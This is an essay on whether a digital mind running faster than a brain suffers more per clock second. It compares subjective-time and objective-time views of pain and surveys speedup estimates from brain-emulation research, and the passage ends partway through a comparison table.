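# Does a Faster Digital Mind Suffer More? Subjective Speed and Clock Rate in Estimates of Suffering

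## The question and the terms it needs

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. People who argue about its speed usually assume, for the sake of argument, that it is conscious and can feel pain, and treat whether this is possible as a separate dispute. A computer can run the same program quickly or slowly, so a digital mind could go through its thoughts and pains many times faster than a human brain does. If speed multiplies suffering, a few thousand very fast minds could suffer more in a year than all of humanity. Otherwise, any estimate of future suffering that multiplies by speed is too high by that factor.

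In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter that existed in draft by 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, running a thousand times faster than the original brain. One second on the wall clock is 1,000 seconds for the upload, or about 17 minutes. If the upload were connected to a video camera, the outside world would seem to slow down a thousandfold. While a dropped coffee mug fell, the upload could finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails. A mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which gives the upload between six and seven minutes.

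If the upload is in pain, is one second of that pain a thousand times as bad as one second of the same pain in a human? Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise this problem using the examples of prison sentences and choosing whose pain to relieve first. They explain that familiar ethics has no ready answer because human brains all run at much the same speed, so no moral rule has had to specify which kind of time it refers to.

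### From clock rate to speedup

Whole brain emulation, also called "uploading", would make a digital mind by copying a particular brain's structure in enough detail to reproduce how it works. In the version Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, technicians scan a brain finely enough to capture its neurons and their connections, perhaps after preserving it and cutting it into thin slices. They combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, then run the resulting model on a powerful computer. The emulation might live in a virtual world or control a robot body.

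Speed is easiest to think about in emulations, because each has an original to compare with. The speedup, r, is how many times faster a mind runs than it would at ordinary human speed. The upload with the coffee mug has r = 1,000. For a digital mind that doesn't copy a brain, it is much less obvious what "ordinary human speed" would be.

Clock rate, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, is a property of the chip and not of the mind. Tomasik (2011) later added an explanation to *Sentience and clock speed*, an online forum thread about the upload passage, that compares the clock to traffic lights. The clock's signal opens and closes paths in the circuit, so each operation waits its turn. Raising the clock rate shortens the waits. A commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, an online essay by the Oxford philosopher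 Andreas Mogensen, pointed out that it doesn't make the signals themselves travel through the chip any faster.

A high clock rate does not by itself make a fast mind. Suppose a program needs N cycles, one after another, to reproduce one second of a brain's activity, and the processor completes f cycles per second. Then

r = f / N

A program that needs three billion cycles per emulated second runs at r = 1, an ordinary human pace, on a chip with three billion cycles per second. Doubling the clock rate doubles r. But a more detailed emulation that needed three trillion cycles per emulated second would run at r = 1/1,000 on the original chip, even though the chip ticks about three million times for every firing of the fastest neurons. You therefore can't work out r from the ratio of ticks to firings without knowing N, the number of cycles needed per emulated second.

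### Objective, subjective, felt and judged

Objective time is time as measured by a clock that stays with the subject. The clock's location matters because, under relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025) therefore uses the time on the sufferer's own (idealized) clock, on which all observers will agree. An astronaut on a very fast ship has an r of 1 because her brain keeps pace with her watch, so she is not a slow mind in the relevant sense.

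Subjective time is r multiplied by objective time. It is the time the same mental process would have taken at ordinary human speed, such as the upload's 17 minutes. An engineer could calculate it from the program and the hardware without asking the upload anything, because despite its name it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or impression.

Felt duration, a separate concept, is how long an experience feels while you are having it. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, and who said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Nobody supposes that the student's whole brain had begun running a hundred times faster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar point about stimulant drugs, which can make thoughts race so that more time seems to have passed, but probably do little to the speed of the brain's basic operations. More likely, the brain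 switches between thoughts more quickly and spends less subjective time on each.

Judged duration is how long the subject believes an experience lasts. In Mogensen's example, someone is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever after that the pain lasts no more than five. Her mistaken belief doesn't make her any better off.

These are distinct, and a fast upload in pain may not feel time passing slowly. Mogensen observes that time will seem to pass neither fast nor slowly to a mind that perceives the world in the way that is normal for it, and this holds for emulations at high clock speeds as much as for people and hummingbirds. The upload with the camera sees the mug fall slowly because the mug is slow relative to the upload's processing (and, if the upload was recently a person, because it remembers how mugs used to fall). In a virtual world that ran at the upload's own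 speed, the mug would seem to fall normally. One second of pain by the clock would then contain 17 minutes of pain that seemed to pass at an ordinary rate.

The literature uses "subjective duration" for more than one of these things. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean the quantity fixed by the speed of the process. Mogensen mostly means felt duration, and compares minds by asking whether the psychological variables that make time feel slow or fast within one person have different normal values in another mind. An argument that felt duration is morally unimportant therefore does not by itself show that the speed of the process is unimportant too.

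### Adding up a pain

To say that one pain is a thousand times as bad as another, you need a way to measure a pain that lasts. The standard method takes the pain's intensity, meaning how bad it is at a given moment, and adds it up over time. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reproduces a passage from 1881 in which the economist Francis Edgeworth sketched this idea. He imagined a perfect instrument that registers a person's pleasure from moment to moment and traces it as a curve on a steadily moving plate. The happiness between two moments is the area between the curve and the zero line. For pain, the curve dips below the line and the area counts as suffering.

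Kahneman and colleagues give three conditions under which this is the right method. Adding a stretch that is neither good nor bad must leave an episode's total value unchanged. Making a moment better must never make the whole episode worse. Swapping one part of an episode for a better part must improve the whole, whatever comes before or after. Anyone who accepts these conditions has to rank episodes by an integral over time of some non-decreasing function of momentary feeling. If differences in intensity are measurable, a slightly different set of conditions gives the integral of momentary feeling itself.

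This rule is about how bad an episode was, and people's memories do not follow it. Kahneman and colleagues describe colonoscopy patients in Toronto who reported their discomfort every minute and afterwards rated the whole procedure. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied a good deal in length, but length had almost no correlation (0.03) with the later ratings. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and at the last moment did predict the ratings. But people agree that duration matters once someone draws their attention to it, and Kahneman and colleagues treat neglecting it as a mistake people make when they look back.

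None of the conditions says what the time in the integral is. For human patients there was no need to say. For digital minds there are two candidates, and Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, a draft paper by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, sets them next to each other. Write i for the intensity of the pain at each moment and t for objective time:

suffering by objective time = ∫ i dt

suffering by subjective time = ∫ i · r dt

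If r is constant, the second sum is r times the first. In Edgeworth's terms, the plate moves at the same rate for everybody in the objective version, but in the subjective version it moves r times faster for a fast mind, which stretches the curve sideways.

If a person feels a steady pain of intensity 5 on some agreed scale for ten seconds, both sums give 50. For the upload, "a ten-second pain" could mean ten seconds on the wall clock, or the experience a person has in ten seconds, which the upload gets through in a hundredth of a second.

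| Pain of intensity 5 | Objective time | Subjective time | Sum over objective time | Sum over subjective time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, r = 1 | 10 s | 10 s | 50 | 50 |
| Upload, r = 1,000, ten clock seconds | 10 s | 10,000 s (about 2 h 47 min) | 50 | 50,000 |
| Upload, r = 1,000, ten subjective seconds | 0.01 s | 10 s | 0.05 | 50 |

The two sums differ by a factor of 1,000 in both of the upload's rows, and each equates a different row with the person's pain. By objective time, the upload's ten clock seconds are as bad as the person's ten seconds, and the person's experience run in a hundredth of a second is a thousandth as bad. By subjective time, that faster run is exactly as bad as the person's ten seconds, and the upload's ten clock seconds are 1,000 times as bad. Speed therefore matters under either method, since counting by objective time stops speed from multiplying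 the badness of each clock second but makes a given experience less bad the faster it runs.

The arithmetic assumes that the pain is equally intense at every speed. If running a mind faster also made its pain sharper or duller, that would change i, in addition to any effect of r.

### Three answers

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which supports the second sum. Under this principle, when the length of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They acknowledge that they do not argue for the principle.

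Bostrom and Shulman (2023) include a related idea in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims they put forward "very tentatively" and do not endorse outright. They list several ways one mind or society could contain more conscious experience than another, including more minds, more repetitions of an experience, and greater "Duration (wall-clock time × speed of computation)". If r is the measure of speed, this is again r times objective time. They add that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so the same computation done in half the time yields the same experience in quantity and quality. This claim is about how much experience there is, while the earlier principle was about what counts morally. Someone could accept that the fast and slow runs contain the same experiences and still deny that they are equally bad, which is close to Mogensen's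 position.

There are three positions. On the subjective-time view, the badness of a pain grows with its subjective time, so a physical second of the upload's pain is a thousand times as bad as a second of a person's pain at the same intensity. On the objective-time view, which Mogensen's criticisms tend to support, the badness of a pain of given intensity grows with its objective time, so speed alone does not make a physical second of pain worse. On the no-measure view, which Lee defends, an experience has no built-in felt length that could be used to measure how much pain it contains, so the question of which multiplier to use may have no straightforward answer.

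Even on the subjective-time view, inferring more suffering in the world from a faster chip takes three steps. The first is from hardware speed to the speed of the mind, which depends on how many cycles the mind needs. The second is from the speed of the mind to the amount of pain, and the three views disagree about this step. The third is from one mind's pain to the total, which depends on whether the extra speed is used to run more experience or only to finish the same experience sooner.

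## How much faster than a brain a digital mind could run

Published estimates of r for a humanlike digital mind range from about a thousand to a million or more. Nobody has built such a mind, so the estimates extrapolate from the measured speeds of chips, wires and nerves.

### The proposed speedups

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, "and perhaps millions", given enough hardware. They offer two comparisons in support. Computer clocks tick billions of times a second, which is millions of times the rate at which human neurons fire, and electronic signals can outrun the signals in human nerves. They don't show how to get from these ratios to a speedup. (In the same passage they apply the subjective-time view to the well-being gained from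 a longer life.)

The economist Robin Hanson shows more of his reasoning in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book that forecasts a society of brain emulations. In the chapter *Scales*, he makes one argument about signals and another about computing.

Nerve fibres in the human brain carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. That is about a million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest. If signal delay limits an emulation's speed, Hanson takes this ratio as the maximum speedup for a brain-sized machine, and a smaller machine could run proportionally faster. The low end of his range sets the limit, because at r = 10 million the fast fibres' signals would arrive late in a brain-sized emulation, even though the slow fibres' signals would still arrive on time.

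Hanson's computing argument compares neurons with electronic circuits. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 circuit cycles, an emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson notes that quite complex parallel programs fit into 10,000 cycles, and concludes that speedups of at least a million times seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

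The 10,000 is an assumption, though, and the switching time is far shorter than one clock cycle of an ordinary processor. A chip with a one-gigahertz clock (one billion cycles per second) takes 10 microseconds to run 10,000 cycles. Using that time in Hanson's argument reduces the speedup from a million to 2,000.

In the debate about welfare, Mogensen cites Hanson's figures when he writes that an emulation could conceivably fit many lifetimes of experience into hours. Fitting one 80-year life into an hour would require an r of about 700,000, so this possibility depends on the upper end of the range.

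How fast a digital mind could run depends heavily on how much biological detail it must reproduce. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The supercomputer El Capitan, at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second, would have enough raw arithmetic for r = 1,700 at the bottom of that range. At the top, it would need almost 20,000 years to compute one second of brain activity. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the requirement radically uncertain, because nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs.

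### Why the ratio of clock rates is not the speedup

One tick of a processor's clock and one firing of a neuron involve very different amounts of work. In one tick, a processor core might add two numbers. Before a neuron fires, it combines signals that arrive through thousands of synapses, the connections between neurons.

Neurons also all work at once, whereas a processor core usually has to simulate many of them in turn. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on 11.2 million cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each core had to handle about 7,700 neurons and nine million synapses.

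A smaller simulation shows the difference between the two ratios. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran a standard test model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons fired about three times a second on average, while the chips' clock ticked 1.85 billion times a second, nearly 600 million times as often. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, the record for this model.

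### How much time each step gets

Most brain simulators advance in small steps of brain time. In each step, the program updates the neurons, finds which ones fired, and passes on their signals. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the steps have to run in order, no matter how many processors share the work within each step.

Suppose each step covers an amount of brain time Δ and takes c clock cycles from start to finish. On a chip that completes f cycles per second,

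r = f · Δ / c

This is the earlier formula r = f / N, with N = c / Δ. Since a step takes at least one cycle, r can be at most f · Δ.

Suppose a simulation advances in steps of one millisecond and runs on a one-gigahertz chip. To run 1,000 times faster than a brain (r = 1,000), the machine has one microsecond, or 1,000 cycles, for each step. In that time it must simulate everything the brain does in a millisecond, including sending signals between regions. At r = 1,000,000 it has one nanosecond, or a single cycle, in which light travels 30 centimetres.

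| Brain time per step | r | Machine time per step | Cycles at 1 GHz | Distance light travels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 1 | 1 ms | 1,000,000 | 300 km |
| 1 ms | 1,000 | 1 µs | 1,000 | 300 m |
| 1 ms | 1,000,000 | 1 ns | 1 | 30 cm |
| 0.1 ms | 1,000 | 0.1 µs | 100 | 30 m |
| 0.1 ms | 1,000,000 | 0.1 ns | 0.1 (impossible) | 3 cm |

The last two rows matter because simulators typically update all neurons and synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Finer steps slow the simulation. Engineers designed SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating neurons, around one-millisecond steps, and at first it had to run 20 times slower than real time to simulate the square millimetre of cortex in 0.1-millisecond steps.

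We can use the same formula to explain the difference between Hanson's millionfold speedup and the 22.7-fold speedup that Schöfmann and colleagues achieved. Each step of their simulation covered 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and took 4.4 microseconds to compute, or about 8,000 cycles. Simulating 20 milliseconds, the reaction time of one neuron, therefore took about 1.6 million cycles, about 160 times the 10,000 that Hanson allows. Each cycle was also about 360 times as long as the switching time he uses. Together, these two factors account for the whole difference. To reach a millionfold speedup, engineers would have to compute each step in far fewer cycles and use much faster circuits.

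### Where the cycles go

Adding processors helps only with work that they can share. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work in each step has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can't run the step more than 100 times faster than one processor could. Brains suit parallel hardware well because they do most of their work in parallel. If a neuron takes 20 milliseconds to react, at most 50 reactions can happen in sequence each second, so everything else the brain does in that second has to happen alongside them.

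Arithmetic takes up little of a brain simulation's running time. Schöfmann and colleagues divide each cycle of the simulation into four phases: updating the neurons, collecting signals from those that fired, sending the signals between processors, and delivering them to the right synapses. Updating the neurons took the least time. The equations for a simple neuron are short, but each time a neuron fires, the program has to access thousands of scattered places in memory, and on conventional machines the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

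Schöfmann and colleagues reduced the wait by using chips that keep a small, fast memory beside each core. Because these memories are small, the team needed four chips to hold 300 million synapses. At the same density, a human brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 1.3 million chips, all of which would have to exchange signals.

Feng and colleagues saved memory in another way. Their program regenerates most of the data about a synapse from a random-number formula whenever a signal arrives, instead of storing it. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But regenerating the data works only because the synapses in the model never change. A mind that forms lasting memories presumably needs synapses that change, and would have to store their data.

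Communication sets a further limit. Two machines can work independently only for as long as the shortest signal delay between their neurons, since after that one may need to know what the other's neurons did. A message must therefore cross the network within that delay, divided by r:

r ≤ shortest delay between neurons / time for a message to arrive

A message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop. If two neurons on different machines have a delay of 0.1 milliseconds between them, r can't be higher than about 93. With a delay of one millisecond, the limit is about 930. Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping closely linked neurons on one machine, and signals between distant parts of a brain take longer, which gives the network more time. Still, at r = 1,000 this network would be too slow for any connection between machines with a delay of one millisecond or less.

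The size of the machine matters for the same reason. Hanson's million-fold limit from signal speed applies to hardware the size of a brain, about 17 centimetres long. For a machine 17 metres across, the same calculation gives a limit of roughly 10,000-fold.

Some of the waste is avoidable. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, rather than at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the computing needed for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, though the saving shrinks in large, dense networks with many neurons firing. But they also report that peak processing power has tripled every two years over the past two decades, while the rate at which data move to and from memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, and the rate between chips 1.4-fold. Data movement has therefore become a tighter limit with each generation of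 hardware.

### What speed costs

Hanson argues that over a wide range of speeds, the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, because the brain works in parallel. In a slow emulation, each processor can simulate many neurons in turn. To double the speed, the owner can rent twice as many processors and assign half as many neurons to each. This doubles the hourly bill, but the emulation also experiences twice as much subjective time per hour, so a subjective hour costs the same. Cost therefore matters when estimating how much suffering a fixed budget could produce.

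Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost stays roughly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. In *The Age of Em* he estimates that the proportional range probably extends at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. Shulman and Bostrom adopt the same view, with costs rising almost linearly at first and more steeply as speeds approach the limits of the technology. One reason for the steeper rise is that eventually the work can't be divided any further, so running faster requires faster components. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and a chip's power use grows with both the clock rate and the square of the voltage.

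Recent simulations show both parts of this curve, though over a much narrower range than Hanson's. When Feng and colleagues ran a quarter-size brain on 16 times as many machines, they kept 90% of the ideal gain, so it ran about 14 times faster. With a half-size brain, they kept 93% of the ideal gain when they quadrupled the number of machines. Doubling the number again increased speed by only about 50% and lowered the figure to 71%, because computation no longer covered the time spent on communication. In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulations, going from four chips to eight reduced the best speedup from 22.7 to 15.6. Cost stayed nearly proportional to speed over at most a factor of 16 in these results, whereas Hanson's range covers a factor of a trillion.

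A faster digital mind would also need more power. The four chips used about 12.6 joules for each simulated second. If the energy per synaptic signal stayed the same, a network with 100 trillion synapses and the same firing rate would draw about 4 megawatts at r = 1, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At r = 1,000 it would draw 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Hanson's forecast relies on reversible computing, a different kind of hardware that he expects to use much less energy than a human brain does at the same speed.

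Cost also limits how slowly an emulation can usefully run. A slowed emulation still has to keep its whole state in memory, so once memory is the main expense, slowing it further saves almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's estimate that this happens between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical for emulations, and doesn't expect most of them to run at the fastest affordable speed. At 1,000 times human speed, two emulations can hold a natural conversation in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which they experience as a tenth of a second. At r = 1,000,000 they would have to be within 15 metres.

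### What simulations have achieved so far

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have run slower than a brain, at least where their speed is known. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describe a model with 86 billion neurons that Lu and colleagues ran on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The same program on the same hardware therefore had no single r, because it slowed down as its neurons became more active. The processors had to stay synchronized, so the slowest one limited the speed of the whole simulation.

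The most detailed of the large simulations models the whole mouse cortex. A team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented it in November 2025, after running it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and computes the electrical activity in each one. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

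| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail per neuron | Computing time per simulated second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One square millimetre of cortex, 2026 (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 300 million | Single point | 0.044 s |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 (GeekWire) | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 s |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Single point | 578 s |
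| Human brain, 2023 (*Digital Twin Brain*) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 65 to 118.8 s |
| Human brain, 2026 (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | Not reported |

Feng and colleagues report that the main stage of their runs took about 48 minutes of computation, but not how much brain time it covered, so the speed of those runs relative to a brain is unknown. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives figures for two smaller simulations. A model of one human hemisphere with millions of neurons needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity, which works out to about 94 times slower than real time. A detailed model of part of a rat's cortex takes about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity, or about 860 times slower than real time.

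None of these models is an emulation in the sense that matters here. No one has mapped the individual synapses of a whole human brain, so the human models estimate the wiring statistically from brain scans and anatomical averages. The mouse model lacks plasticity, so its connections don't change with experience, and it leaves out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. Adding such details would require more computation at every step.

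The human-scale model's best time is 65 seconds per simulated second, so reaching r = 1,000 would take a 65,000-fold improvement, and reaching r = 1,000,000 would take a 65-million-fold one. If processing power were the only limit and kept tripling every two years, the 65,000-fold improvement would take about 20 years. If the data rate between chips were the limit and kept improving at its own slower rate, it would take more than 60.

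New designs can beat such trends. The square-millimetre model first ran in real time in 2019, and by 2023 a machine built from reprogrammable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time. Progress has since slowed, with the speedup rising only to 22.7 in three years, though researchers in the field hope for 100. Zanichelli and colleagues think that real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible in the not-too-distant future, probably on a very large cluster at first. A speedup of thousands is still a forecast that depends on hardware and programs nobody has built, and a speedup of a million would also require circuits far faster than today's processor clocks.

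### Why a language model has no agreed speedup

All of this assumes that each step of the program stands for a fixed amount of brain time, as in a neuron simulator, where a step might stand for 0.1 milliseconds. A language model's steps don't correspond to any set amount of brain time, so there is no value of Δ to put in the formula for r. Zanichelli and colleagues rank brain models by how finely they represent time, and they put ordinary artificial neural networks at the bottom, with "no concept of time".

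A model that produces 100 words a second is about 40 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute, and 150 times as fast as a person typing at 40 words a minute. Both ratios compare a model with a human doing a similar task, so they don't measure how much faster a digital mind runs than the same mind at human speed.

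## The argument from one life run at several speeds

The intuitive case for the subjective-time view can begin with a thought experiment from Lee, who asks you to imagine that you must sit through one of two sessions of pain. Both last an hour by the clock, and the pain is equally intense throughout. Just before one of them, all the neural processing in your brain will double in speed, and you know that the hour will then feel exactly like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks the common-sense choice is the other session, for the same reason you would choose one ordinary hour of pain over two, which is mainly that it involves less pain.

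Lee adds that even if the subjectively shorter pain took much more of your day, you would have a strong reason to prefer it, though you might mind the inconvenience. On the objective-time view, the two one-hour pains are equally bad, so you would have no reason to prefer either.

The intuition is harder to resist when the speedup is larger. In *The Subject in Subjective Time* (2024), a master's thesis in bioethics, Devin Kalish borrows a game called Roy from the cartoon series *Rick and Morty*. Someone takes a headset off you, and you remember that you are in an arcade. Your whole life so far, with all its relationships and pains, was a few minutes of play on a machine that ran your brain very fast. If objective time is the right measure, a few minutes of any other game that felt equally good on average would have added as much to your well-being. Kalish can't accept this. Kalish also wouldn't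 swap one second of agony for half a second of the same agony that lasted a million subjective years, although the half-second would be better if only objective time mattered.

Explaining why the Roy life matters is much harder. Kalish compares Roy with a machine that only implants memories of a long life. You would feel the same on waking from either, but the remembered life never happened, and it seems to matter far less. So the importance of the Roy life can't come from how long it seems afterwards. It can't come from any single moment either, because each moment feels just as good or bad as it would at normal speed.

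One suggested reason is an analogy with intensity. Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, argues that a faster subjective rate means more subjective moments of pain in an event of the same length. He points out that if the same electric shock hurts one subject more than another, what matters morally is how much it hurts, and he sees no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen replies, in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, that the analogy instead separates the duration of a sensation from the duration of its cause. If you touch a hot stove, the intensity of your pain differs from the stove's temperature, and the time the burning sensation lasts likewise differs from the time your hand spends on the stove. We should care about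 how long the sensation lasts, but we can measure that with a clock.

### Simone's replays

Mogensen thinks the strongest support for the subjective-time view comes from an example involving a digital mind. From birth, a woman called Simone has tiny probes throughout her nervous system that record everything it does, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness doesn't depend on the material that supports it, so each simulation creates a new person who has the same experiences Simone had. The runs differ only in the clock speed of the hardware, so one takes less than an hour and another takes decades.

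Suppose Simone lived for 80 years and once had a toothache for a day. In a one-hour replay of her life, r is about 700,000 and the toothache lasts an eighth of a second. The copy's toothache is as bad as Simone's if we measure by subjective time, but one 700,000th as bad if we measure by objective time, which also shrinks every pleasure in the copy's life by the same factor. The objective-time view also implies that halving the clock rate would double the value of a happy copy's experiences without changing any event in her life.

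Many people naturally think the speed of the replay makes no difference. Mogensen restricts this claim to the part of a person's welfare that depends only on how her experiences feel, since speed could affect her life in other ways. For instance, a copy who wanted to watch her grandchildren grow up in the outside world could not do so if her life were replayed in an hour.

The example doesn't depend on computers, since biological minds could also go through the same physical changes at different speeds, as the philosopher Brad Saad pointed out to Mogensen. A commenter on Mogensen's paper imagined two identical brains, one of which undergoes the same events as the other at twice the speed. The commenter thought any plausible theory of consciousness and value should give the two brains' experiences equal weight.

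Lee's choice and Simone's replays support different parts of the subjective-time view. Lee's example holds clock time fixed and suggests that more subjective time makes a pain worse, while Mogensen's holds subjective time fixed and suggests that more clock time doesn't. Someone could accept Lee's verdict and still think that both kinds of time count. If the multiplier were the square root of r, for example, Lee's faster hour would be about 1.4 times as bad as the ordinary one, but the toothache in the one-hour replay would be only about 1/840 as bad as Simone's. Getting the full multiplier of r requires the claim that all of Simone's replays contain equal suffering.

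### The steps of the argument

The argument for that claim, and for the subjective-time view, goes as follows:

1. From the inside, Simone's life and all the replays of it are indistinguishable.
2. Lives that are indistinguishable from the inside contain equal suffering.
3. So Simone's life and all the replays contain equal suffering.
4. The replays take very different amounts of objective time, but the same amount of subjective time.
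5. So subjective time is the right measure of how long a pain lasts.

Step 1 assumes that when the program slows down, the experience slows down with it. Kalish defends this by arguing that if you slowed every function of a mind but its experience carried on at the old rate, the mind would experience hearing your words before you said them.

The argument's moral conclusion depends on step 2. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a blog post, defends a very similar principle, that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have one is exactly what it is like to have the other. The idea is that a pain is bad because of how it feels, so two pains that feel exactly the same can't differ in how bad they are.

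Step 4 depends on whether the mind feels anything during the waits between the processor's operations, which are longer at a lower clock rate. A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* argued that these waits matter no more than periods of unconsciousness. If the mind feels nothing during them, a slow replay contains no more clock time of pain than a fast one, so even the objective-time view would count the replays as equally bad.

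*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a paper that classifies objections to machine consciousness, quotes a harder version of the problem from the philosopher Derek Shiller. If you stop a computation halfway through an experience and restart it a millennium later, has the subject had one enormously long experience, or was there only a gap in which she felt nothing? Anyone who says there was only a gap has to explain why the much shorter waits in a slow replay are different. Mogensen assumes that a slower clock makes the experiences fill more time, and notes that the argument he criticises needs the same assumption.

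Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation. If the replays contain equal suffering, objective time can't be the right measure, but something other than subjective time might explain why they are equal. In his 2023 working paper, Mogensen suggests that neither kind of time may matter in itself. Longer pains might be worse because of some deeper property that usually accompanies length, and the replays might share that property. For copies of the same person, this makes no practical difference, because if every replay contains the same total amount of the property, a replay that runs r times faster contains r times as much of it per objective second. But the alternatives could give different answers when we compare different kinds of minds.

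In the published version of the paper, Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that step 5 follows if step 3 is true, but he disputes the reasoning that leads to step 3.

### Which moments to compare

Mogensen objects to the word "indistinguishable". Someone in the last minute of six minutes of pain might be unable to tell her situation from that of a person who has been in pain for one minute and falsely remembers five more. The second person has clearly suffered less. But the two experiences match only in their final minute, and would have been easy to tell apart earlier.

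Mogensen therefore requires the match to hold throughout. On his definition, two experiences are indistinguishable if the subject could not know at any point, from how things feel to her then, that her experience has a feature the other lacks at the same point. To apply this to experiences that take different amounts of time, we need a way to pair the moments of one with the moments of the other.

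We could pair the experiences in the two lives by clock time, measured from the start of each life. Suppose Simone broke her leg at 40, and her copy breaks her leg 30 minutes into the one-hour replay. The copy's broken leg is then paired with whatever Simone experienced when she was 30 minutes old. These experiences differ in almost every way, so step 1 is false on this pairing. Defenders of the subjective-time view can fairly object that we have assumed from the start that clock time is what matters, and Mogensen agrees.

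If we pair the moments by subjective time instead, the copy's broken leg is paired with Simone's. The two lives then match throughout, and step 1 is true. But Mogensen thinks this pairing assumes the other answer in the same way. In the working paper, he says he aims to show that the argument begs the question.

A defender might try to avoid the choice by allowing any pairing. Two experiences would then be indistinguishable if there is at least one way to pair their moments one to one so that the subject can't tell the moments in any pair apart. Simone and her copies pass this test without anyone having to say which kind of time matters.

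Unfortunately, some pains that differ in badness also pass. Mogensen imagines a mind that exists for exactly one second and feels a constant pain throughout. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds, so every moment feels like every other. He compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. Pair each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment

f(t) = 2t

of the longer one. The moment a quarter of a second into the shorter pain then goes with the moment half a second into the longer one, and the end of one goes with the end of the other. Every moment has exactly one partner, and the subject can't tell any moment from its partner. According to step 2, the two pains are equally bad. But the longer pain is exactly like the shorter one at every point and lasts twice as long, so Mogensen concludes that it must be worse.

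### Does the counterexample beg the question?

Mogensen may seem to have assumed that clock time matters. Vacchablogga rejects a similar argument for the objective-time view, which holds that ten minutes of pain is more pain than five. More pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and it isn't equal if time seems to pass twice as fast during the ten minutes. The dispute is about whether that difference affects how bad the pain is.

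This complaint doesn't apply to Mogensen's example, because both pains in it happen to the same mind at the same speed. The longer one lasts twice as long in both subjective and objective time, so both views count it as twice as bad. To deny that it is worse, you would need a more radical position, such as Lee's. Lee accepts that five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain may not differ intrinsically as experiences.

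A third pain makes the problem for the subjective-time view clearer. Suppose we also run the same mind at half speed for two seconds, with the same constant pain.

| Constant pain of intensity 5 | Objective time | Subjective time | Sum over objective time | Sum over subjective time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: normal speed (r = 1) | 1 s | 1 s | 5 | 5 |
| B: normal speed (r = 1) | 2 s | 2 s | 10 | 10 |
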